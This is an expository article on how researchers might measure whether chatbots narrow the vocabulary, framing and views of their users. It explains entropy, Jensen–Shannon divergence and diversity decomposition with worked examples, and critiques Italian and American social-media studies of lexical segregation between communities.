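# Measuring Whether Conversational AI Narrows the Language and Views of Its Users

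## The question and the ideas needed to measure it

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of language, framings or beliefs across a population. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have increasingly suspected conversational AI of causing it since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Such chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and that write by repeating this prediction. People use them to draft emails, polish essays and talk through opinions. If hundreds of millions of people do this with the same few models, their vocabulary, and perhaps their views, could drift towards those the models produce most often. This drift is hard to measure, partly because researchers developed many of the tools for comparing how groups talk to study the opposite problem, in which online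 communities drift apart.

### The worry and its opposite

The fullest statement of the worry is *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) of the University of Southern California. It draws together other people's studies and describes a loop. Models learn the statistical regularities of their training text, which overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies. Training strengthens this tilt because it rewards frequent, easily generalised patterns and smooths over rare ones. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of what they liked. This makes answers more helpful but less varied in style. Users absorb the model's patterns, and their writing goes into the training data of later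 models.

Less variety in language can help people as well as harm them, so a study that measures a fall in variety has not yet shown harm. Sourati and colleagues report that when a model polishes people's writing, it becomes harder to infer the writer's politics, personality, gender or age. People who fear surveillance may welcome this. But people at risk of Alzheimer's disease show early signs in their language, such as dropped articles and repetition, and a model that corrects these could hide them from a doctor. Sourati and colleagues also grant that too much diversity makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects.

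The last part of the loop, in which the model's habits become the user's own, seems the least well supported. Much of the evidence concerns AI-assisted text, which a model wrote, edited or suggested in whole or in part. Much less concerns unaided language, which a person produces without a model's help at that moment. Sourati and colleagues list the lack of studies that follow people over time among their open questions.

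Others share the worry but blame different causes. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail*, stresses that people now hand over writing itself, whereas earlier technologies only assisted them. Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, object that developers train models on stylised writing and leave out most spoken conversation. The linguist Emily Bender, in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, complains of a "LinkedIn average", the bland corporate prose that people get when they turn to a chatbot for polish. The article also mentions that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", have become more common in conversation.

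Chatbots may also affect people who never use them. Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that he would feel pressure to conform if many people around him spoke and thought in a certain way. This is a conjecture about social pressure, but if non-users do change along with users, comparing the two groups will understate the effect and could miss it altogether.

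Chatbots could also make language more varied. In *Language models and language change*, Trott contrasts the homogenisation hypothesis with what he calls the nova hypothesis, in which micro-languages multiply rapidly, each tuned to one user or one model. People's idioms would diverge, and they would rely on models to translate between them. In a footnote, he adds a third possibility, that people will start to avoid whatever sounds like a chatbot. There is at least anecdotal support for this. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches AI at a journalism institute, told Axios that he now tries to keep em dashes out of his writing. Trott tentatively expects homogenisation over the next few years because most people use one of a handful of models, few try to coax unusual language out of them, and models trained on human feedback produce less varied text than models without that training.

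Usage figures support the first of those reasons, with some caveats. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, up from the 900 million that CTV News reports for late February. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) gives an outside estimate of the same order, from the market research firm Sensor Tower, of one billion monthly users of ChatGPT's app in June. The number of users is not exactly the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which says that users are counted by login if they sign in and by browser cookie if they do not. Someone with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, can therefore be counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable figure for distinct individuals.

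When OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, it said that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined. This is the company's own figure, and one app can serve several models. Still, it suggests that chatbot use is concentrated, with a large share of the world's users getting their suggestions from one developer.

### Terms from two fields

Most of the older vocabulary comes from research on social media. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly meet views like their own and have few ties to outsiders. For example, someone who thinks the earth is flat can join an online group whose members agree, even if none of their neighbours do. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which members also exclude and discredit outside voices. The survey uses this distrust to distinguish an echo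 chamber from a filter bubble, in which an algorithm hides opposing views but a user who meets them may well be persuaded. The looser definition is easier to measure, because replies and follows leave a record and distrust often does not.

Polarisation is the divergence of political attitudes towards the extremes. A town polarises over a proposed bypass if residents with mixed feelings become rare while firm supporters and firm opponents both grow in number. Alatawi and colleagues treat polarisation as a common attribute of echo chambers, but either can exist without the other. For example, the town can split over the bypass even if all its residents talk to one another.

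Lexical segregation is the degree to which communities use different words when they discuss the same subject. If cyclists usually call a collision a "crash" and motorists usually call it an "accident", the two groups are lexically segregated on that subject. A cycling forum and a baking forum also have little vocabulary in common, but that isn't evidence of lexical segregation, because they discuss different subjects.

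Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, as distinct from the topic and the exact words. In discussing a new bus lane, one neighbour might stress journey times and another fairness to people without cars. Sourati and colleagues cite the example of US Senate speeches on abortion, in which Democrats emphasise fairness and rights while Republicans focus more on purity and sexual morality. A chatbot could change a person's framing without changing their vocabulary, or the reverse, so the two need separate measures.

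Homogenisation is a property of a population of texts, not of a single text. For example, the opening sentences of job applications might once have differed and now mostly follow one pattern, even though each letter may be better than the one its author would have written alone. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenisation in essays as reduced diversity across users' outputs, and allows that individual quality may rise at the same time. A teacher who grades essays one by one could therefore see only improvement.

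### From a text to a number

Most measures of variety begin by turning text into a word distribution. A researcher splits the text into words, decides whether "crash", "Crash" and "crashes" count as one word or three, counts how often each word occurs, and divides each count by the total. If a cyclist's posts contain "crash" 30 times and "accident" 10 times, and we ignore every other word, the distribution is 0.75 for "crash" and 0.25 for "accident". The shares always add up to one. The distribution doesn't record word order, so "the car hit the bike" and "the bike hit the car" have identical distributions.

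The same procedure works for units other than words, and the choice of unit determines what a researcher can detect. Trott gives two phrases from work on grammatical templates, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". They share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun, so a count of such templates would treat them as the same.

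Entropy puts a single number on how varied a distribution is. It measures how hard it is, on average, to guess the next word drawn from the distribution. Each word carries a surprise equal to the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its share, so a word with a share of one half carries 1 bit of surprise and a word with a share of one quarter carries 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by how often each word occurs:

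H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of word i. If "crash" and "accident" each have a share of one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If "accident" rises to 0.9 and "crash" sinks to 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess of "accident" will nearly always be right. If only one word remains, the entropy is zero.

The effective number of words is easier to interpret than entropy in bits. It is the number of equally common words that would give the same entropy, and it equals 2 raised to the power of the entropy.

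| Shares of the words | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.83 |

The second row describes a speaker who knows two words but almost always uses the same one. A count of distinct words would not show this imbalance, which matters because a chatbot can narrow a vocabulary without eliminating any words, by making some much more common than others.

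Entropy describes one distribution. To compare two, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they have no words in common. In the earlier example, the cyclists' distribution was 0.75 for "crash" and 0.25 for "accident". If the motorists' is the reverse, averaging the two gives 0.5 for each word, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each group on its own has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the divergence is 0.19 bits, which is the variety that appears only when the groups are combined. The same subtraction can split a population's total diversity into a part within communities and a part between them.

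This measure allows a more exact statement of the disagreement between Trott's two hypotheses. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) represent each writer as a distribution over style features and define a population's diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of writers. In their mathematical model, each writer has a preferred style but gives some weight, λ, to the chatbot's style. They compare a shared language model, whose style is the same for all users, with personalised models that adapt to each user. A personalised model learns partly from its own user, with weight ρ, and partly from the population average.

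Suppose that all writers have the same λ. A shared model eventually shrinks the differences between writers to 1 − λ times the differences between their preferred styles. With personalised models, the factor is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). For λ = 0.5, a shared model halves the differences. Personalised models that take two thirds of their feedback from their own users (ρ = 2/3) leave three quarters of the differences, and models that learn only from their own users (ρ = 1) leave them all.

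The factor never exceeds one. Personalisation in this model can preserve variety but cannot add any, because nothing in it pushes writers beyond their own preferences. The nova hypothesis would need another mechanism, such as a chatbot that exaggerates its user's quirks. Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with 10 features of style, with λ varying from writer to writer. After 200 rounds, the average divergence was about 0.057 when the personalised models learned only from the population and 0.171 when each learned only from its own user. They chose the settings for illustration and did not estimate them from real writers, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

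### Two fears about exposure

Researchers who study echo chambers and those who study chatbots both ask how the language people are exposed to changes the language they produce. On social media, recommendation systems and people's preference for the like-minded give different groups different things to read. Echo chamber researchers fear that this will drive the groups apart, which would increase the divergence between them. With chatbots, the fear is that a shared model will make everyone more alike by giving them similar suggestions. Divergence would then fall, which echo chamber researchers might well report as an improvement.

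Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) likened the chatbot feedback loop to an echo chamber in a preprint of the same title, but left the comparison out of the published article. The comparison is partly right, because in both cases people keep encountering a narrow range of views. But researchers can compare people in an echo chamber with people outside it, and much of the existing method depends on doing so. If nearly everyone uses the same model, few people are left for comparison, and the model may have indirectly influenced all of them.

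The two fields also differ over personalisation. Alatawi and colleagues say personalised recommendations help form echo chambers, while Sourati and colleagues list personalised models among the possible remedies for homogenisation. Both could be right, because a chatbot that adapted to each user's style and opinions might keep language varied across the population while repeating each user's own views back to them.

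## Deciding what counts as narrowing

Suppose cyclists and motorists both start using a chatbot, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their vocabularies then falls. The two groups may have picked up each other's words, so each group has gained variety and the population has lost none. Or both may have replaced some of their own words with ones the chatbot uses often, so the population has lost variety. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also needs to measure total diversity (the variety of words in the whole population's pooled text) and within-community diversity (the average variety of words inside each community).

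### How total diversity splits

The subtraction that gave the divergence for "crash" and "accident" also ties these quantities together. If two communities supply equal amounts of text, the average of their distributions is simply the distribution of the pooled text, so:

entropy of pooled text = average entropy within communities + Jensen–Shannon divergence

This identity only rearranges the definition of the divergence, so it holds for any texts, regardless of how people write. In *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) interpret the divergence as the average amount of information that one randomly drawn word carries about which community it came from.

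Converting the entropies to effective numbers of words turns the sum into a product:

total diversity = within-community diversity × between-community factor

The last factor is 2 raised to the power of the divergence. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of how to measure variety, interprets it as the effective number of isolated communities. It equals 1 when all communities use words in the same proportions, and 2 when two communities of equal size have no words in common. Within-community diversity is a geometric mean because it is calculated by averaging entropies. For example, two communities of equal size with 2 and 8 effective words have a within-community diversity of 4, not the ordinary average of 5.

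Ecologists split species diversity the same way. In 1960 R. H. Whittaker described the diversity of a landscape as the product of the average diversity at each site and the differentiation among sites. In 2007 Lou Jost showed how to define the two parts so that, in effective numbers, they always multiply to the total and neither constrains the other. Ten ponds that each contain the same ten species in equal numbers have the same total diversity as ten ponds that each contain a single, different species. But draining one pond would remove no species from the first landscape and a tenth of the species from the second.

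### Four synonyms and a chatbot

Suppose that cyclists and motorists produce equal amounts of text and have four words for the same event. A chatbot uses one of these words far more often than the others, and both groups shift their word frequencies halfway towards the chatbot's.

| Shares of each word | collision | crash | accident | bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
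| B at the start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A after moving halfway | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B after moving halfway | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the start, each community has an entropy of 1.722 bits, or 3.30 effective words. In the pooled text, each of the four words has a share of one quarter, so the entropy is 2 bits, or 4.00 effective words. The divergence is the difference, 0.278 bits.

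After the move, A's entropy is 1.639 bits and B's is 1.861, so the average is 1.750 bits, or 3.36 effective words. The pooled shares are 0.475 for "collision" and 0.175 for each of the others. Their entropy is 1.830 bits, or 3.56 effective words. The divergence is the pooled entropy minus the average, or 0.080 bits.

Suppose instead that the chatbot never appeared and the communities withdrew into echo chambers. A's distribution becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and B's becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45).

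| | Total diversity | Within-community diversity | Divergence (bits) | Between-community factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.278 | 1.21 |
| Halfway to the chatbot | 3.56 | 3.36 | 0.080 | 1.06 |
| Echo chambers | 4.00 | 2.77 | 0.531 | 1.44 |

The echo chambers fit what researchers have found on social media. *Language bubbles in online social networks* (2025), a study of Italian political talk on Twitter, found that isolated communities had vocabularies that were both distinct and poorer. With the chatbot, divergence has fallen and within-community diversity has risen, so a researcher who checked only for those two signs would conclude that the communities were healthier, even though the population's vocabulary has shrunk by 11%. Total diversity does not detect the echo chambers, because it stays at 4.00 while they form.

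The rise in within-community diversity comes entirely from B, the motorists. They seldom used "collision", the word the chatbot uses most, so adopting it evens out their vocabulary and raises their effective number of words from 3.30 to 3.63. A already used the word often, and its effective number falls from 3.30 to 3.11. The average for the two communities also depends on how far they have moved towards the chatbot's usage. It is 3.47 a quarter of the way there, 3.05 at three quarters, and 2.56 if both communities copy the chatbot completely. The misleading improvement therefore occurs when communities have only partly adopted the chatbot's usage, as most populations of chatbot users probably have now.

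B also gives up more of its word choices than A does, although its figure improves. Motorists have changed 30% of their word choices and cyclists only 15%. The motorists' two favourite words have fallen from 50% to 35% of the pooled text. None of the summary figures would show whose language is disappearing, so a researcher has to look at the words themselves to find out.

Real communities are rarely the same size. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the version of the divergence for any number of communities, each with its own weight, and the split works the same way. The weights can affect total diversity as much as the chatbot does. If cyclists had written 90% of the text at the start, total diversity would have been 3.55, almost exactly the figure the chatbot produced, without any change in how people wrote. A comparison over time therefore needs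 fixed weights. Otherwise, a forum that merely attracts more cyclists will appear to be narrowing.

### Variety within a person, between people and between groups

The same split works for individuals. Total diversity is then the product of the variety within each person's language, the differences between people in the same group, and the differences between groups.

An office has two teams of two people, and each person always uses the same word for "important". In one team the words are "crucial" and "vital", and in the other they are "key" and "major". Each person has an effective vocabulary of 1. The difference between teammates doubles this to 2, and the difference between teams doubles it again to 4 for the whole office. All four people then start using a chatbot to edit their memos, and it uses "crucial", "vital" and "key" equally often for each of them. Each person's effective vocabulary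 rises from 1 to 3, but the differences between people and between teams disappear, so the office's total falls from 4 to 3.

If the chatbot had rotated between all four words, the office's total diversity would have stayed at 4, but nobody could have told one colleague's memos from another's. Homogenisation would not have occurred, at least for this set of words, and something would have been lost only if it matters who wrote each memo. A study that measures only differences between writers, as Thejaswi and colleagues' model does, would report that those differences had collapsed completely, so it seems safest to report the total alongside its parts.

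Many published measurements of vocabulary concern variety within a single text, the equivalent of one colleague's memo in the office example. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analysed 14,262 papers from all 44 editions of CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. One of its measures, MTLD, tracks how far a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat. MTLD rose by 18.9% between the 2021–2023 editions and the 2024–2026 editions, the first whose papers could have been written with widely available chatbots. The study presents this as evidence against homogenisation, but the office example shows that every text can become more varied while the collection becomes less so.

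The study's measure of shared phrasing addresses narrowing more directly. For each year, the study drew samples of 25 papers, cut each paper to its first 2,000 words, and calculated the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers in the sample. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, ranged from 0.42% to 0.45% between 2021 and 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. This is weak evidence that chatbots made the papers more alike, because the rise began three editions too early for chatbots to have caused it and disappeared in the year when authors presumably used them most.

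More varied vocabulary within a text may even be a sign of chatbot use. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that abstracts from 2026 contain about 10% more distinct words than abstracts of the same length from 2022. When models rewrote human drafts for the study, the rewrite had a higher density of distinct words than the draft in 74% of cases with OpenAI's model and 81% with Anthropic's Claude. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, found that every model's output had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every domain tested. The gap may be inflated because some human texts were short, but it persisted for emails of similar length. Mistral Large had a middling score for variety and still repeatedly began its texts in the same few ways.

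Similar reversals appear when researchers count ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model suggested similar ones to different people. Measures of wording and ideas can also give opposite results. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, a study of over 160,000 US applications, found that essays written after ChatGPT's release used more varied words to express more uniform ideas.

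### When convergence helps and when it costs

Some convergence is useful. If two hospital wards have different names for the same dose, patients are safer once everyone uses the same name. Shared conventions make text easier to read and check for errors. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, adds that they help people teach a language. Second-language writers may gain the most. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, cite evidence that language model assistance narrows the gap between native and non-native writers.

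The same narrowing removes information about who is writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts weakened when a language model rewrote the text. The drop was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after such models became available. This drop is an upper bound on what happens in practice, because a single model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors use chatbots more selectively. Some authors may welcome the change because they fear that reviewers will mark down foreign-sounding prose, while others may feel that the text no longer sounds like them. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which voice assistants had a similar effect on speech, leading people to soften their accents.

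Minority usage is at particular risk because the style that users converge on is rarely neutral. Sourati and colleagues argue that models pull language towards the norms of English-speaking and socioeconomically advantaged populations. People who don't already write that way would have to change more to match those norms. Chang suggests that a chatbot that worked well in Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, could let people use the language for more of daily life and greatly increase the amount of Hakka text. But if most of the training text came from one dialect or from formal writing, the same chatbot could displace local vocabulary, kinship terms and ways of being polite. A researcher who only counted Hakka texts would then see a revival and miss the loss of variety within the language. Chang's argument is conceptual, and nobody has yet measured this effect for Hakka.

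Narrowing may also make groups worse at solving problems together. Dong and Yakura start from a 2004 theoretical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which showed that diverse groups of problem solvers can outperform groups of individually abler ones, because people who picture a problem differently look for solutions in different places. The result concerns ways of thinking, so a fall in the variety of words is relevant only if the words reflect different approaches. For example, cyclists who switch from "crash" to "collision" may think about road safety as they did before.

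Dong and Yakura tested a version of the idea by asking native and non-native speakers of English to write creative metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from a model, and some used a model only to help explain metaphors they had thought of themselves. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each metaphor was to the centre of all the others on the same topic. A lower score means the metaphors were more varied.

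| Average similarity to the centre | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI helps with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced a more varied pool of metaphors than the native speakers. When the model suggested ideas, both pools narrowed and the gap between them was no longer detectable. The narrowing is well supported, but the claim that AI removes the non-native speakers' advantage is less secure, because the change in the gap was not statistically significant. Independent raters, who did not know which metaphors involved AI, generally rated those written with the model's ideas as more creative. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the suggestions, even though this narrowed the pool.

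Thejaswi and colleagues turn this conflict of interest into a game, which gives one way to say when convergence has gone too far. Each writer chooses λ, the weight they give to the chatbot's style. Writers gain from being easy to read (b), lose from departing from their own preferred style (c), and gain from being distinct from other writers (θ). If all writers are alike in these respects and b is greater than 2θ, each does best by choosing:

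λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

The choice that would be best for everyone together is:

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

The second θ appears because a writer who keeps a distinctive style also makes the others more distinct, and self-interested writers ignore this benefit. For example, with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose λ = 2/3, which keeps a third of their original differences, when the best choice for the group is λ = 1/2, which keeps half. If nobody cares about being distinct (θ = 0), writers choose λ = 3/4, which is also best for the group.

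The formulas rest on strong simplifications, including the assumption that writers' departures from the chatbot's style are unrelated to one another, and nobody has estimated b, c or θ from real writers. Even so, the two cases show that the amount of convergence is a poor guide to the harm unless a study also measures how much people value the differences they are losing. Writers converge more in the second case than in the first, but they converge too much only in the first.

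## Measuring vocabulary differences between online communities

In the earlier examples, cyclists and motorists were already sorted into two groups. On a real platform, a researcher has to find the communities before comparing their words, and choices at both steps affect the result. *Language bubbles in online social networks*, by Alessandro Bellina and colleagues, is a useful example because it covers the whole procedure, from raw tweets to a statistical test.

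### From retweets to communities

Bellina and colleagues collected about 14 million tweets posted by 583 Italian accounts between 2018 and 2022. News outlets ran 546 of the accounts, and politicians and parties ran the other 37. The researchers used keywords to select tweets on three politically sensitive topics (immigration, vaccines and climate) and three more neutral ones (sport, music and cars), and analysed each topic separately.

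They first linked accounts that share an audience. If many of the same people retweet both a newspaper and a party leader, those two accounts have a strong link. This assumes that a retweet is an endorsement. A link's weight ranges from 0, if nobody retweets both accounts, to 1, if the same people retweet both in the same proportions. They dropped accounts with too few retweets on a topic, which left between 96 accounts (for cars) and 135 (for music).

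The researchers then used a stochastic block model to find communities. The model assumes that every account belongs to a group and that the links between two accounts depend only on their groups. The fitting procedure searches for the grouping that gives the shortest complete description of the network. This also determines the number of groups and partly guards against finding groups in pure noise. The researchers ran the procedure 100 times, combined the results, and merged any group of fewer than 10 accounts with a related one. This produced four to eight communities per topic.

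To measure how far apart two communities are, they gave each link a length of 2 minus its weight. Accounts with identical audiences are therefore 1 apart, and accounts whose audiences barely overlap are almost 2 apart. If two accounts have no direct link, the distance d between them is the total length of the shortest route through other accounts. The network distance between two communities is:

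D = 1 − (average of 1/d over all pairs with one account in each community)

For example, if every account in one community has a link of weight 0.5 to every account in the other, each d is 1.5 and D is 0.33. D is 0 when the communities have exactly the same audience and 1 when no route connects them. A community's isolation is its average distance from all the others.

### From tweets to vocabularies

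The researchers next removed function words, such as the Italian for "the" and "of", and tried to reduce the remaining words to their dictionary forms. They name WordNetLemmatizer as the tool for this, but it works on English, so it probably left most Italian endings unchanged and treated "migrante" and "migranti" as different words.

They then dropped the 1,000 most common remaining words. When they ranked words by frequency, frequency fell roughly in proportion to rank for about the first 1,000 words and more steeply after that. They interpret these first 1,000 or so words as a core vocabulary that all speakers share. The dropped words were only about 2% of the distinct words, but they must have made up a much larger part of the text. Finally, they used a statistical filter to keep only the words that an account used more than expected, given its output and the word's overall frequency.

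These steps remove much of what accounts have in common, so the accounts look more different from one another. The researchers note that their lexical distances are generally high for this reason. A single distance from this procedure is therefore a poor measure of how differently two communities talk. Comparing distances to see which communities are further apart is more informative.

The lexical distance between two communities is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs with one account in each. The between-community divergence in the previous section instead compares the communities' pooled text. Suppose two office teams each have one person who always writes "crucial" and one who always writes "vital". The teams' pooled vocabularies are identical, so the divergence between the teams is zero. But half of the cross-team pairs use different words, so the average over pairs is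 0.5 bits. The pairwise average mixes differences between individuals with differences between groups, so a researcher who wants only the differences between groups should pool the text first.

Each account also received three scores. Vocabulary size is the number of distinct words left after filtering. The second score is the entropy of the account's word distribution. Completeness is 1 minus the divergence between the account's words and everyone's words combined, so it is low for an account with an unusual vocabulary. Each community's scores are the averages over its accounts.

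Bellina and colleagues tested these scores on artificial accounts built from essays by learners of English, children's stories, and difficult literary works such as *Ulysses*. Average entropy was 9.76 bits for the learners' essays, 10.54 for the children's stories and 11.69 for the literary works, or about 870, 1,490 and 3,300 effective words. Vocabulary size rose in the same order, but the gap between the learners' essays and the children's stories was no larger than randomly mixing the accounts could produce. The entropy gap between those two groups was larger than random mixing could produce, which is a modest reason to prefer entropy to a count of distinct words.

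The artificial accounts all had the same number of tweets, but real accounts vary, and one that tweets more will use more distinct words even if its language is no richer. The researchers do not report equalising the amount of text per account, so isolated communities could have smaller vocabularies partly because they tweet less.

### Distant communities use different words

The main results are rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. For comparison, the researchers repeated the whole analysis on 1,000 rewired networks for each topic. In these networks, every account stayed as active as before, but retweeters and retweeted accounts were matched at random.

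| Topic | Communities | Network distance and lexical distance | Same, rewired average | Isolation and vocabulary size | Same, rewired average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 0.59 | −0.25 | −0.72 | 0.48 |
| Vaccines | 4 | 0.58 | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.49 |
| Climate | 6 | 0.64 | −0.42 | −0.61 | 0.48 |
| Sport | 7 | 0.52 | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Music | 8 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.36 |
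| Cars | 5 | 0.51 | −0.37 | −0.31 | 0.48 |

On all six topics, communities that were further apart in the network differed more in vocabulary, and more isolated communities had smaller vocabularies. Entropy and completeness also fell with isolation. The link between isolation and vocabulary size was strongest for the three sensitive topics.

Every correlation differed from those in the rewired networks at the 5% level. This shows that the real networks differ from random ones, but not necessarily that the correlations are strong, because the rewired averages are mostly far from zero. In rewired networks, the more isolated communities had *larger* vocabularies. For sport, the correlation between isolation and vocabulary size is only −0.20, but it passes the test because the rewired average is 0.50.

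The number of communities is also very small, and the figure of −0.77 for vaccines comes from only four. The researchers plotted thousands of points by repeatedly drawing 60% of each community's accounts, but this adds no new communities. When they used a different method, the Louvain algorithm, to identify communities, most of the results held up, but the correlation between isolation and vocabulary size weakened to −0.44 for immigration and disappeared for cars.

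The study does not establish a cause. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that isolation might impoverish a community's language, or that communities with a narrow vocabulary might become insular. Politicians and news outlets also tailor their language to their audiences, so the differences may reflect communication strategy more than how ordinary people talk. And some communities probably discuss different topics, such as football and volleyball, which would not count as lexical segregation.

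### A divided network with a shared vocabulary

An earlier study of Italian social media, *Lexical convergence and collective identities on Facebook* (Brugnoli, Cinelli and colleagues, 2019), found much less difference in vocabulary between two communities that hardly mixed. It covered 34 Facebook pages about science and 39 that promoted conspiracy theories, with about a million comments from 2010 to 2014. The researchers scored users by how they divided their likes between the two kinds of page, and about a million users gave at least 97.5% of their likes to one kind. This exaggerates the division somewhat, because anyone who gave only one like necessarily gave 100% to one side. But users also commented mostly on their own side's pages. Those on the science side wrote roughly 93% or more of their comments on science pages, and those on the conspiracy side wrote about 99% of theirs on conspiracy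 pages.

Despite this, the two communities shared 38,258 words, or 67% of the science vocabulary and 61% of the conspiracy vocabulary. These shared words accounted for over 97% of all the words they wrote. Individual vocabularies were also similar in size, with a median of 73 words for science users and 88 for conspiracy users.

The 97% is less striking than it sounds. Words that occur only once or twice make up much of any word list but little of the text, and they often appear in one community rather than another by chance. Communities can also share words but use them at different rates. The cyclists and motorists who differed over "crash" and "accident" shared all their words but still had a divergence of 0.19 bits.

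Brugnoli and colleagues report that most words were about equally common in both communities. However, they compared frequencies by subtraction, which makes almost any rare word look equally common in both. If one community uses a word once in every 10,000 words and the other uses it three times, the second uses it three times as often, but the difference is only 0.0002. Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so most differences will be tiny. The largest difference was for "animale" (animal), which science users wrote about six more times per thousand words than conspiracy users did. Conspiracy users wrote more often about "popolo" (the people) and politics. These differences seem to reflect what the communities discussed at least as much as how they discussed it.

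The two Italian studies need not contradict each other. Brugnoli and colleagues kept the common nouns, verbs and adjectives, many of which Bellina's team would have removed as core vocabulary. Brugnoli's team also asked how similar two communities are, whereas Bellina's team asked whether similarity falls with distance. Similarity could fall with distance even if all the communities were very similar. Running both procedures on the same text would show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of method.

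The Facebook study also found that, among more than 57,000 pairs of users who commented on the same posts, pairs who had done so more often had more similar vocabularies. This could mean that people pick up each other's words, which would be directly relevant to whether they pick up a chatbot's. But frequent commenters also write more, and longer samples of text tend to look more alike because chance affects their word counts less. The researchers tested a version of this objection by shuffling the vocabularies among users, but shuffling also breaks the connection between how often people comment and how much text they have written. The test would therefore be expected to give a significant result even if the amount of text explained the whole pattern.

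### Partisan words and partisan meanings

Karjus and Cuskley (2023), in *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, instead compared frequencies by division. They sorted 10,986 American Twitter users by the news outlets they followed in 2021. Left-leaning users followed at least two outlets rated as left and no others, while right-leaning users followed at least two rated as right or leaning right and no others. These criteria separate the groups clearly but exclude everyone who followed a mix of outlets, so the two groups probably differ more than typical Democrats and Republicans do.

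For each word, they divided the share of right-leaning tweets that contained it by the share of left-leaning tweets that did. "Communist" was 17.4 times as common on the right, and the sparkles emoji was 13.8 times as common on the left. Only 416 users wrote "communist", and 631 used the emoji. A small group can produce a very large ratio, so division can exaggerate the importance of rare words, while subtraction can hide them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a reasonable compromise because a word contributes more to it when the word is common and the groups use it unequally.

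Two groups can also use the same word with different meanings, which word counts can't detect. To find such differences, Karjus and Cuskley used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words found in similar contexts have similar lists. They trained one set of embeddings on each side's tweets, aligned the two sets, and measured how far apart each word's two lists were. Among the more common words, "woke" and "lit" were some of the most divergent, along with several face emoji.

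They then checked eight of the highly divergent words and emoji by hand, rating 320 pairs of passages for similarity of meaning. The ratings ranked the eight in almost the opposite order to the embeddings, with a rank correlation of −0.9. Emoji caused most of the mismatch. Their embeddings diverged because the two sides used them in different contexts, but the raters thought they meant much the same. This suggests that a difference in topic can easily be mistaken for a difference in meaning. It does not show that the embeddings were wrong about the vocabulary as a whole, because all eight came from the divergent end of the list.

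Where the raters found a difference, the two sides mostly used the same meanings in different proportions. For example, "vet" more often meant a military veteran on the right and an animal doctor on the left, but both meanings occurred on both sides. The groups could therefore still understand each other.

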